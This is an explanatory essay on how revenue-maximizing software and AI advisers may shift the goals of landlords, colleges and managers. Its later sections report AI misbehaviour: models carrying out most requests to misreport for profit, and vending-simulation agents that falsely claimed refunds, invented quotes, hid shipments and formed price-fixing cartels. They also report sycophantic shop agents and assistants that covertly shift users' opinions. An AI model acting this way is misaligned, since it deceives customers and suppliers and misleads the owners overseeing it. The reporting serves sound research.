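Airbnb can also change which price is best for a host. In a test that Wahi describes, Airbnb offered selected hosts a higher place in its search results if they gave a 20% discount. The host with costs of $60 a stay made a profit of $218 a week from two stays at $200. Three stays at $160 would bring $225.60, so the host gains by accepting if the higher place attracts a third guest. Airbnb's fee would also rise, from $62 to $74.40. But if competing hosts all accept the same offer, none of them moves ahead of the others, and this host may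 still get only two guests, for a profit of $150.40.

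## Colleges that set financial aid with enrollment software

Public and non-profit colleges declare more aims than landlords do, usually including educating students whose families can't afford the price. This makes it harder to argue that colleges only ever wanted revenue. Yet many now use software to help decide how much financial aid to offer each applicant, and they usually set it to raise enrollment or revenue.

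### How aid became a way to recruit students

Colleges give two kinds of grants. Need-based aid helps close the gap between a college's price and what a formula estimates a student's family can pay. Merit aid doesn't depend on that gap. It sometimes rewards good grades, but it is often just a discount to attract a student whose family could pay in full.

Most colleges once kept their admissions and financial aid offices somewhat separate, according to New America's *ACE's Startling Discovery*. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, private colleges that were short of money began to manage the two together and use aid to compete for wealthy and high-achieving students. This approach became known as enrollment management. By 2005, most four-year colleges had an enrollment manager in charge of both offices, according to The Atlantic's *The Best Class Money Can Buy*.

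Alex Engler's 2021 Brookings study, *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education*, describes how the software works. First, a statistical model is fitted to data on past applicants' grades, test scores, home addresses, family finances and grants, and often on how many of the college's emails they read. The model estimates how likely each new applicant is to accept an offer, and how a larger grant would change that. These estimates can be combined to predict the yield, which is the share of admitted students who enroll. Second, an optimizer or staff members compare ways of distributing grants and choose the one with the best predicted result.

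If the list price is T and an applicant offered a grant of a dollars will enroll with probability p(a), the college can expect that applicant to bring in

p(a) × (T − a).

A larger grant makes the applicant more likely to come but lowers what the college collects. EAB's *Strategic Use of Grant Aid, 101* (2018), a guide by a large consulting firm, gives the example of a college that charges $10,000 and has admitted 100 students:

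| Grant to each student | Students who enroll | Net tuition revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 15 | $150,000 |
| $2,000 | 30 | $240,000 |
| $5,000 | 40 | $200,000 |

Raising the grant from $2,000 to $5,000 attracts 10 more students, who pay $50,000 between them. But the college also gives another $3,000 to each of the 30 who would have come anyway, which costs it $90,000.

Colleges can repeat this calculation for different groups of applicants and add constraints. SAS's *Optimize financial aid strategy to meet enrollment goals* (2017), a software company's blog post, gives the example of a university that can't discount its tuition by more than 70%, needs at least 300 new students and wants them to have SAT scores of at least 1200. The example includes no minimum number of students from poor families.

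The method resembles airline pricing, but colleges know much more about their customers. An airline guesses who can pay more by whether a traveler stays over a Saturday night, while a college receives a form listing the family's income and assets.

### One needy student or four wealthier ones

Suppose a college charges $20,000 and has $20,000 to spend on grants. It can give a full scholarship to one student who can't pay anything, or $5,000 each to four wealthier students. Washington Monthly used this example in about 2013 to explain why colleges discount tuition.

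| | One student with high need | Four wealthier students |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to each | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Total grants | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Tuition each one pays | $0 | $15,000 |
| Net tuition revenue | $0 | $60,000 |

A college that wants revenue should choose the four students, while one that wants to widen access should favor the student with high need, who probably can't attend without the money. To choose that student, the college would have to value enrolling them $60,000 more than enrolling the other four.

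The difference in revenue may be smaller in practice. A student from a poor family may bring a federal Pell Grant, worth up to $7,395 in 2025–26 according to *The Shifting Role of Institutional Aid*, a 2026 report from NACAC, an association of admissions counselors. Some of the wealthier students might also have come at full price. If three of them would have, the college could have collected the same $60,000 from them and given the needy student the full scholarship. Software that predicts whether admitted students will enroll can help a college find discounts it doesn't need to give, and the money saved could help it widen access.

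A college that chooses the four may still care about more than money, since it could use the $60,000 to cover the tuition of three needy students the following year.

Even a college with room for all five students might turn away the fifth, who is needy. A grant is often tuition that the college would never have collected, and EAB advises colleges not to treat aid as an expense to minimize. Enrolling the fifth student would cost the college only some extra teaching and services. But the four wealthier students have an average discount of 25%, and adding the fifth would raise it to 40%. If the college's board has set a limit of 30%, the college can't admit that student on a full scholarship, even though doing so wouldn't lower its net tuition revenue.

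### What colleges ask the software to do

At least 700 American colleges used enrollment algorithms by 2021, according to Engler's Brookings study, although some may have used them only to predict enrollment. In a survey that EAB published in its 2018 guide, nearly 90% of private colleges used an outside firm for at least some of their aid optimization. Among public universities, 44% didn't optimize aid.

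Firms that help colleges set financial aid mostly advertise higher enrollment and revenue. In marketing quoted by Burd (2026) in *The Subprime PLUS Loan Crisis*, EAB promises that every dollar of aid will serve a college's "enrollment and net tuition revenue goals". Another firm's software, Othot, minimizes aid by default while maintaining enrollment. Carnegie's *Financial Aid Optimization* quotes a University of Maine official who credits the firm with raising first-year and transfer enrollment by more than 10% and increasing net tuition revenue.

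The firms also say that colleges choose their own goals. Human Capital Education tells clients that they set the priorities and it supplies the modeling. EAB warns that revenue, diversity and students' academic records usually conflict, and asks leaders whether they would accept missing a revenue target if they met all the others. New America's *The Story the Enrollment Management Industry Likes to Tell* (2021) treats the claim that these tools are neutral as the industry's defense of itself. The claim is true of the mathematics, since an optimizer can maximize anything a college can count. But Engler expects colleges to choose yield or net tuition, which are easy to measure and suit admissions offices.

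EAB also recommends that leaders discuss "philosophical questions" when they set enrollment goals rather than in meetings about aid strategy. This is sensible if leaders review the goals every year. If they don't, the staff who see how the aid policy affects applicants may never get a chance to object to it.

In 2021, college staff still usually designed aid policies by hand and used software to predict the results. But one large public university had let an optimizer design its scholarships for out-of-state students. Engler reports that its yield rose from 12.1% to 14.8% while it gave out less aid, partly through a new, smaller scholarship worth 4% to 8% of tuition. The university had already been using a consulting firm's algorithm, so this was a comparison between two tools. More recently, firms such as Liaison (*Financial Aid Optimization*) have advertised AI that recommends aid decisions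 in real time.

Yield is a poor proxy for education because a student who enrolls may not graduate. Engler cites a study in which an extra $1,000 in unsubsidized loans reduced low-income students' likelihood of graduating by more than 5%. A college that attracts a student with a small grant and leaves the family to borrow the rest may meet its enrollment target while making that student more likely to drop out.

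### Where the grants went

Merit aid has grown faster than need-based aid. NACAC compared full-time dependent students in 1999–2000 and 2019–20. The share receiving merit grants from their college rose 18 percentage points at public colleges and 19 at private ones. The share receiving need-based grants rose 10 points at public colleges and fell slightly at private ones. At private colleges, the median merit grant rose 136% after inflation, compared with 60% for the median need-based grant.

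By 2019–20, the median grant at public colleges was $4,000 for recipients from the richest quarter of students and $3,374 for those from the poorest quarter. After all grants, students from the poorest quarter typically still had to pay about $12,000 a year at public colleges and more than $16,000 at private ones. NACAC also cites an earlier study of 339 public universities, which found that the average share of financial need they met fell from 72% to 66% between 2000–01 and 2016–17.

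Merit aid has continued to spread at public colleges. Brookings' *Financial aid for students without financial need*, a 2026 series covering 722 colleges, reports the share of first-year students without financial need who received merit aid. At the leading public universities, that share rose from 35.7% in 2019–20 to 41.0% in 2024–25. At other public colleges, it rose from 36.6% to 45.0%.

Burd identified 41 universities that gave generous merit aid but left poor families with large gaps between their aid and the cost of attending. In 2023 these universities spent $2.4 billion on students without financial need, while families earning $30,000 or less had to cover an average of $18,000 a year after grants. Many parents took out federal Parent PLUS loans. Burd picked these universities because they seemed among the most aggressive, so they don't represent colleges in general.

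By contrast, *The Merit Aid Illusion* (Jason Delisle and Cody Christensen, American Enterprise Institute, 2019) found that subsidies to low-income students rose relative to those for high-income students between 2003–04 and 2015–16. It compared what students paid after grants with what colleges spent on them. According to Inside Higher Ed, Delisle and Christensen argued that merit aid figures often include "notional" discounts. If a college raises its list price by $5,000 and gives every wealthy student a $5,000 scholarship, its merit aid increases, but those students pay the same as before.

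Both accounts could be right, because a college can increase its subsidy to poor students while its costs rise faster. The subsidy is better evidence of how much the college is willing to give up for these students, and the remaining gap is better evidence of whether they can afford to attend. But none of these studies compares colleges that use the software with similar colleges that don't, so they can't show how much of the change the software caused.

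### Other pressures on colleges

Cuts in state funding, which people often blame for the growth of merit aid at public universities, seem to explain only part of it. Ohio cut its funding per student by nearly 30% in roughly the five years before 2013. Miami University, a public university in Ohio, missed its enrollment target by 350 students in 2009 and began to pursue high-achieving students from other states, partly with merit scholarships. Nationally, though, NACAC reports that state funding per student was the same in 2024 as in 1999, after inflation. Public universities' costs have risen faster than state funding, but private colleges, which don't depend on states in the same way, adopted enrollment management first.

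Rankings gave colleges another reason to pay for students with high test scores. The University of Alabama has spent more than $2 billion on merit aid since 2003, when it declared that it wanted to become a national university. That ambition, which was new or at least newly stated, could have led to much of this spending without any software.

Competition may have mattered most. Washington Monthly describes how merit aid spread through Ohio's private colleges after Ohio Wesleyan introduced it in the 1980s. Denison University had rejected merit aid in 1977 because it expected a bidding war. After losing applicants to other colleges, it started a small program in the late 1980s, then expanded it in 1994 on consultants' advice. Oberlin held out until 1993, when its faculty approved merit aid after months of debate. Kenyon's president, S. Georgia Nugent, campaigned nationally against merit aid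 while her college increased its own.

Competition can lead a college to shift aid from needy students to wealthier ones even if it values access as much as before. Suppose a college values enrolling a needy student at $30,000. While wealthier students are willing to pay the full $20,000 tuition, a full scholarship costs the college at most the $20,000 another student would have paid for the same place, so it offers the scholarship. Once rivals start to discount, the college may need that $20,000 for grants to keep four wealthier students, who would still pay $60,000 between them. It will then stop offering the scholarship, though it still values the needy student at $30,000.

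Some colleges also fear closing, which would leave them unable to help needy students at all. In *Algorithms Are People Too*, Weiner defends predictive models on the grounds that even a small fall in enrollment can be catastrophic for colleges that depend on tuition.

But discounting may not make colleges safer once they all do it. The Brookings series argues that competing discounts can eventually eliminate the extra revenue. Colleges could all end up poorer even if each follows sound advice from its own software, whereas the landlords who used RealPage may have gained by raising rents together.

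Most of the college presidents in a survey reported by Washington Monthly don't seem to have shared Nugent's regret. The survey asked 841 presidents whether they would end aid for students without need if their competitors did the same. A quarter agreed, and nearly 60% weren't interested. Some may have doubted that competitors would keep their word, or wanted merit aid for its effect on test scores.

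### Attempts to protect need-based aid

Some elite colleges once protected need-based aid by agreeing not to compete on price. The 23 members of the Overlap Group, including the whole Ivy League, discussed students whom more than one of them had admitted and agreed on each student's aid. They said this let them reserve their money for the neediest students. The Justice Department called it price fixing and sued in 1991, and the Ivy League colleges agreed to stop. According to the Brookings series, a new agreement to reduce discounts for wealthy students would almost certainly attract the department's attention.

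The colleges that limit merit aid today are mainly private ones with very large endowments. The 36 in the Brookings series spend an average of $124,908 per student and collect $57,286 from each. They also have plenty of applicants willing to pay full price, so limiting merit aid costs them less than it would cost a college like Denison.

Baylor University waives tuition and fees for families earning $50,000 or less. The waiver is in effect a constraint that protects some low-income students, while Baylor is free to optimize what everyone else pays. University officials say that more low-income students now stay enrolled. But the waiver doesn't cover room and board, and it doesn't by itself require Baylor to admit a set number of low-income students. Burd reports that Baylor also remains one of the most aggressive universities in giving discounts to affluent students.

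Colleges can also build access into the calculation. EAB describes universities that add points to the academic scores of some applicants, such as those whose parents didn't go to college, so that they qualify for larger merit grants. *Optimizing Financial Aid Allocation to Improve Access and Affordability to Higher Education* goes further by including access and affordability in the objective, alongside enrollment and revenue. Colleges that have dropped merit aid altogether seem to be rare. Kenyon was experimenting with smaller cuts to merit aid in about 2013, but its dean of admissions saw no way to stop offering it unless competitors did too.

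In July 2026 the federal government capped new Parent PLUS loans at $20,000 a year and $65,000 in total for each student. The Daily Record (2026) reported that some colleges were raising money or cutting expenses to offer more scholarships. They could be doing this out of generosity, but a college that wanted only revenue might do the same. If a family needs to borrow $20,000 a year for four years, the cap leaves it $15,000 short. A college that would otherwise have an empty place would bring in more revenue by giving the family a $15,000 scholarship and collecting the other $65,000.

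### Have colleges' goals changed?

The clearest change is in who makes the decisions. Enrollment managers with targets for revenue and class size now oversee aid officers, whose main job was once to judge need. Consultants often supply the model. Many colleges have also adopted net tuition revenue as a working target, which is a reasonable proxy for financial health but doesn't measure access.

The explanation that colleges found better ways to pursue the same goals fits the weaker private colleges fairly well. They had to survive to do anything else, and they learned that discounts could help. It is less convincing for universities that could afford to help poor students more but chose to spend the money on their reputations.

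A change in goals is more plausible for colleges than for landlords. Nothing in Camden's public statements suggested that it had ever knowingly given up income to keep people housed, while many colleges had reserved their grants for needy students and some had resisted merit aid even as they lost applicants. Some colleges now seem to value access less than before. But Denison and Oberlin had begun to drop their resistance to merit aid by the early 1990s, well before colleges had today's software, so the software probably didn't start the change. Engler thinks that algorithms haven't fundamentally altered colleges' incentives and have mostly made colleges better at what they were already doing.

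Administrators may also still care about the families they leave with large bills. Burd told Higher Ed Dive in 2026 that everyone knows about the gaps, but that colleges engage in "magical thinking" about graduates helping their parents repay the loans. Administrators who had stopped caring would have less need to believe that graduates will help. Marquette, DePaul and Loyola, three of the universities on Burd's list, have denied steering families into the loans.

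Researchers could learn more from the objectives and constraints that colleges give their software, but colleges and vendors rarely publish them. Researchers could also compare public universities before and after they adopted the software with similar universities that never did, since many had not adopted it as of 2018. A college could also use its own software to find the cheapest way to enroll ten more low-income students. If this would cost very little revenue and its leaders still refused, it would be hard to believe that they valued access for its own sake.

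## Experiments on people who pursue goals through AI

Colleges, landlords and airlines chose their own software, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the pressures that led them to buy it. In studies of individuals, researchers can avoid this problem by giving a tool to some people at random and comparing them with others who work without it.

### Setting a goal for a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave Americans a chance to cheat for small amounts of money. Each participant watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

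In the first study, with 597 people, some reported the rolls by hand and others had to let a simple program report for them. The second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to use the program. The results for those who used it were very similar in both studies:

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
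| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to imitate | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Participants who wrote rules had to spell out the lie in order to cheat, for example by telling the program to report a 6 whenever the die showed a 3, while those with the dial could cheat without mentioning a false number. The dial had seven settings, each with a target total between 35 and 60, and the program altered the rolls until they added up to the target.

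Setting the dial is much like choosing an optimizer's objective. A landlord who tells software to maximize revenue doesn't have to say which tenants should pay more or move out. But the experiment tested lying, which most people are taught from childhood not to do, and raising the rent isn't lying. Its results may therefore apply less to weaker scruples, such as a dislike of empty apartments.

The 15% honesty rate probably exaggerates how many people wanted to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have had about a 14% chance of picking it. If the settings were evenly spaced, a participant who moved the dial one notch away from accuracy gained only about four cents but counted as a partial cheat. Relabeling the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" didn't change the result, but the relabeled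 dial still had only one honest setting.

But firms also decide how much weight to give each goal. An executive who would never agree to stop caring about building occupancy might agree to give it slightly less weight.

#### Did the participants' values change?

In the first study, participants were assigned to the dial at random, so those who used it were probably about as honest to begin with as those who reported by hand. The dial is unlikely to have turned most of them into dishonest people within minutes. Köbis and colleagues suggest instead that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that cheating bothers them less when they can get a machine to do it without telling it how.

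If participants had cared only about whether the reports were true, the dial should have made little difference, because a report is just as false no matter who makes it. Many seem to have cared more about not telling the lie themselves. The value v that a landlord places on a filled home might include a similar feeling, such as a dislike of personally asking a tenant for more than they can afford. Software can remove that part of v without changing the landlord's mind about whether people should have homes.

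The dial may also have changed what participants believed was allowed. A setting labeled "maximize profit" could suggest that the researchers considered profit an acceptable aim. The researchers asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, but found no clear pattern in the answers.

Neither explanation works very well for the people who wrote rules. They had to state any lie in full, yet the share who were honest was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reported by hand. The researchers hadn't expected this. Perhaps making one dishonest decision that covers all ten rolls is easier than lying several times in a row.

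About half the people used the program whichever version they were offered, although the researchers had expected more to use it when it came with a dial or training data. So people don't seem to have sought out the tool that made cheating easiest, which suggests that a tool can encourage dishonesty even if its users didn't choose it for that reason.

A later experiment gives some evidence against a change in values. 695 people earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Each person declared it once by hand, once by writing instructions for a machine and once by writing instructions for another person, in random order. If instructing a machine had made people care less about honesty, those who did it first should have declared less when they later reported by hand. The researchers found no effect of the order, but nobody in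 this experiment used a dial.

#### Agents who refuse

Participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language cheated much less than those who used the dial. In the die-roll task, about 25% of instructions asked for some cheating, and participants didn't clearly ask for more of it from machines than from people. In the tax task, they asked machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and people to declare 85.0%.

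Human agents were much less likely than AI models to carry out requests to cheat as much as possible. Across the two tasks, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of these requests, although they could earn more by complying. Four AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions was the most effective way to stop the models. A general reminder about honesty was much less effective with most of them. All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

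Suppose a company's leaders give 100 instructions that most people would consider wrong. Staff who behaved like the human agents would carry out 25 to 40 of them, and software that behaved like these models would carry out 60 to 95. Replacing the staff with the software would change the decision-maker, so the company would act less ethically even if its leaders had the same values and gave the same orders. Something similar may have happened when landlords moved pricing away from leasing agents.

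*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating to machines made people less selfish in a game where a group's members risk losing their money unless they contribute enough between them. It also cites an experiment in which people who could choose a human agent to divide money for them tended to pick one who would give little away. Similarly, a chief executive who doesn't want to be harsh in person can hire a harsh manager, whether or not the company uses software.

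### Writing assistants that take sides

Other experiments have measured people's opinions after they worked with an AI system. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others were in two groups that used an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue to one group that social media was good for society and to the other that it was bad.

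Participants were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue for the side their assistant favored. Accepting the assistant's suggestions without thought doesn't fully explain this, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. People who finished quickly were more affected, but the effect was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on the post.

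In a survey afterward, 45% of participants whose assistant had praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without help. The effect on opinions was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction. Few participants noticed that the suggestions were one-sided. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% noticed, and more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

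The researchers didn't ask for participants' opinions before the task, because people who have stated an opinion may feel committed to it. They asked at the end what participants had thought beforehand, and even these recollections had shifted slightly toward the assistant's side. Executives who say, years after buying software, that they only ever cared about income may be right, but their memories could have shifted too.

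#### Larger experiments and warnings

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later paper by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, improved on this design with two experiments on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the findings in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. Those given an assistant that favored the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and their opinions shifted less, so new information can't explain the whole effect. The shift also occurred among the about 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions.

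The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people several weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with an AI assistant moved toward the assistant's position, while the opinions of those who wrote without one didn't move. A person's view of the death penalty depends partly on their values, so a change in that view is closer to a change in goals than a change in opinion about social media is.

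The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others afterward, but "nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

It isn't clear why the suggestions change writers' opinions. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, or may adjust their opinions to avoid contradicting themselves. *Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes that suggestions draw writers' attention to the assistant's ideas, and that writers accept those ideas more easily because they still feel in control. It doesn't establish that this process causes the change in opinion.

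These experiments don't show how long the shifts last either. The new opinions might fade by the next morning, or grow stronger with daily use. The researchers also made the assistants one-sided on purpose, and most writing assistants are probably less biased.

An AI assistant can affect what people write even when nobody has told it to take a side. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that heavy use of AI led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. Heavy users more often said that the writing wasn't in their own voice, so their neutral essays may not mean they had changed their minds. In a separate test on essays from 2021, language models changed the essays' meaning even when asked to correct only the grammar.

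Software that advises a business is often one-sided by design. A pricing program that maximizes revenue recommends prices for that goal every morning, and never recommends accepting less money to keep a tenant. A warning that the program ignores other goals might not help much if managers respond like these writers. But managers see the results of following the advice, whereas someone who writes a post about social media doesn't find out whether it was right.

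### Value judgments in conversations with Claude

People also bring their own decisions to AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that this was leading users away from their own values. It analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They count a value judgment as distorted if it is inauthentic, meaning it doesn't fit the person's own deeper values. One of their examples is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. The person knows the forest matters ecologically, but a conversation with an AI system might subtly pressure them to decide that economic needs come first. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of someone thinking of leaving a job who begins to put pay and job titles ahead of creative fulfillment,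 which they care about more. This resembles what Nguyen calls value capture.

A single conversation rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. They looked for users who handed moral judgments over to Claude, and rated each conversation on a four-level scale:

- None: Claude helps the user work out their own values.
- Mild: the user occasionally asks what Claude thinks about a question of values.
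- Moderate: the user regularly relies on Claude to say what is right or wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- Severe: the user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude, and might say that they trust nobody else's ethical guidance.

One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but this is a loose standard. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the correct rating in all but the severe cases.

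According to Anthropic, the potential for distorted value judgments was severe in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate in 1 in 210 and mild in 1 in 70. Together, the three levels account for about 2% of conversations, or roughly 30,000 of the 1.5 million. Conversations about relationships were the most likely to carry some risk. In business and finance, about 1.2% had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

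Sharma and colleagues found no case in this sample where a user's value judgments had clearly been distorted. But they could detect one only if the user recognized the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, perhaps by saying they regretted ignoring their instincts. The method is therefore least able to detect the largest changes, because someone whose values had changed completely would be happy with the new ones and would not complain.

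The study measures delegation. A user who asks Claude whether a friend has behaved badly, and accepts the answer, has let Claude make the judgment. This could also change the user's goals if they start to judge people by Claude's standards without asking it, but the researchers couldn't test for that because they couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next.

#### What users thought of these conversations

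Users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true for distortion of beliefs, of value judgments and of actions.

Users gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had actually made a distorted value judgment or acted against their own values. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they hadn't realized the beliefs were false.

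Users who leave feedback may not be typical, and they rated whole conversations without seeing what else Claude might have said. But an experimental study in *Science*, described in The Transmitter, found something similar. People trusted AI systems more when the systems flattered them, were more likely to return to those systems, and often called them objective or fair.

A company that chose an AI adviser by asking managers how much they liked it might therefore pick one that flattered them or made their decisions for them. A flattering adviser would tend to reinforce what the managers already wanted, including a habit of keeping buildings full, while one that made their decisions could gradually replace their priorities with its own.

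### From short tasks to organizations

None of these studies measured managers' priorities before and after they began using an AI adviser. The closest evidence about an institution comes from Abdulhai and colleagues, who examined reviews of papers submitted to a recent top AI conference. AI had generated 21% of the reviews. Those reviews gave significantly less weight to the clarity and importance of the research than the others did, and their scores were one point higher on average.

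If the AI reviews scored papers one point higher than human reviewers would have, they raised the conference's average score by about 0.2 points. The conference had started to judge papers by somewhat different standards because some reviewers had relied on software that applied different standards from their own. The organizers may not have chosen this change, and the reviewers may have valued clarity as much as ever.

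Small effects on individuals can add up in an organization that uses one system throughout. Suppose ten managers each misjudge how much a loyal tenant is worth. If some guess too high and others too low, their errors will partly cancel out when they meet to set a policy. If they all use an assistant that undervalues loyal tenants, they will probably err in the same direction, and perhaps nobody at the meeting will notice.

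Unlike the participants in these experiments, organizations can also protect themselves by writing a constraint into the software, having someone review its decisions, or hiring people who disagree with it. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which could make executives more careful about what they ask for.

After trying each method, 74% of participants in the die-roll and tax experiments said they would rather do such a task themselves in future. But employees often can't refuse to use a tool such as pricing software, and those who dislike it most may leave. The company's priorities could then change over the years through turnover, even if no one there changed their mind.

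Researchers could run a better test at a company that introduced an AI adviser in stages. Before any managers had the adviser, researchers could ask them to choose between pairs of results for a 100-apartment building, such as 97 tenants paying a total of $145,500 a month or 96 paying $145,536. A year later, they could ask again with the adviser switched off, and compare managers who had used it with those still waiting for it. Because the revenue is given for each option, a new belief about demand couldn't explain a different answer. If only the managers who had used the adviser became willing to lose a tenant for $36 a month, and their bonuses hadn't changed, the adviser would probably have changed what they valued.

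## AI systems that run or advise a business

Unlike pricing software, a general AI system such as Claude or ChatGPT can be given a goal in ordinary language and can fill in some of what its owner leaves out. It has learned from human writing that shopkeepers normally refund customers for spoiled food, so it may give refunds even if nobody mentioned them. But its guesses about what the owner wants depend on its training, and the owner may never find out what it assumed.

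These systems can also do far more than set prices, so their instructions need to rule out more. RealPage's software could recommend a rent that was $60 too high, but it couldn't email a competing landlord to propose a price agreement or tell a plumber that another firm had quoted less.

An owner can also talk to a general AI system. A landlord who doubts a recommended rent can ask for the reasons, and the system can ask how much the landlord cares about keeping the building full. The answer could help them avoid a badly chosen objective. But persuasive explanations can change what the landlord cares about. One-sided writing assistants changed people's opinions even when researchers had warned them of the bias.

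### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told the model to "generate profits" by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius, as the staff called it, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

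Claudius lost money, mostly by being too generous. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, gave some items away, and let customers talk it into discounts. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers worked at Anthropic and so got a 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

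Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. The shop's owners still wanted a profit, but if Anthropic was right, they had handed the decisions to a manager that put more weight on pleasing whoever was talking to it.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools largely ended the weeks of losses in the project's second phase. Claudius also got an AI boss, Seymour Cash, which set targets and whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But cutting discounts was a proxy for making money, and the two agents gave money away in other ways. Refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the boss approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

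The agents also made legal mistakes that a human manager might have avoided. They were ready to sign a contract locking in a January price for onions until an employee told them about a 1958 law against onion futures. Claudius offered someone $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to guard the shop. Nobody had told it to obey employment law, presumably because that seemed unnecessary.

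### A simulated year of business

Andon Labs had already been testing AI models on a simulated vending business. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that even the best models had runs in which they misread delivery dates or forgot orders, and rarely recovered. A later version, *Vending-Bench 2*, gives each model $500 and a year to run a machine, with dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs instructs the model to maximize its profits and tells it that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count.

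By 2026 models were much better at running a business, and some made money in ways most owners would probably not want to defend in public. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6 set a record partly by falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model listed "Refund Avoidance" in its year-end notes as one reason for its success. Later models behaved no better toward suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

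| Model | Average balance after a year | Some of its conduct in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Claimed to have paid a refund that it hadn't |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competitors' quotes when negotiating |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Gave suppliers false price histories |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods that it hadn't paid for |

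Andon Labs also runs an "Arena", in which several models operate machines at the same location. Some of the models tried to fix prices. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of one game in which all the models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself to take their customers. According to TechRepublic, Claude Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later made similar proposals.

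Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later in the same run considered presenting an agreement as "market stabilization". In other business simulations, the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten.

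Price-fixing doesn't seem necessary for high earnings. GPT-6 Sol made more money than Opus 5 in the September 2026 tests without colluding, and Fable 5 finished last in an Arena where it was the only model to propose price-fixing. It is less clear whether a model can do as well without deceiving anyone, since GPT-6 Sol did deceive its suppliers. Opus 4.8, the most honest of the recent Claude models, did poorly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model showed none of the deception seen in its immediate predecessors, but it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did. Those losses look more like a result of incompetence than of honesty. When Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, it usually seemed worried about punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons.

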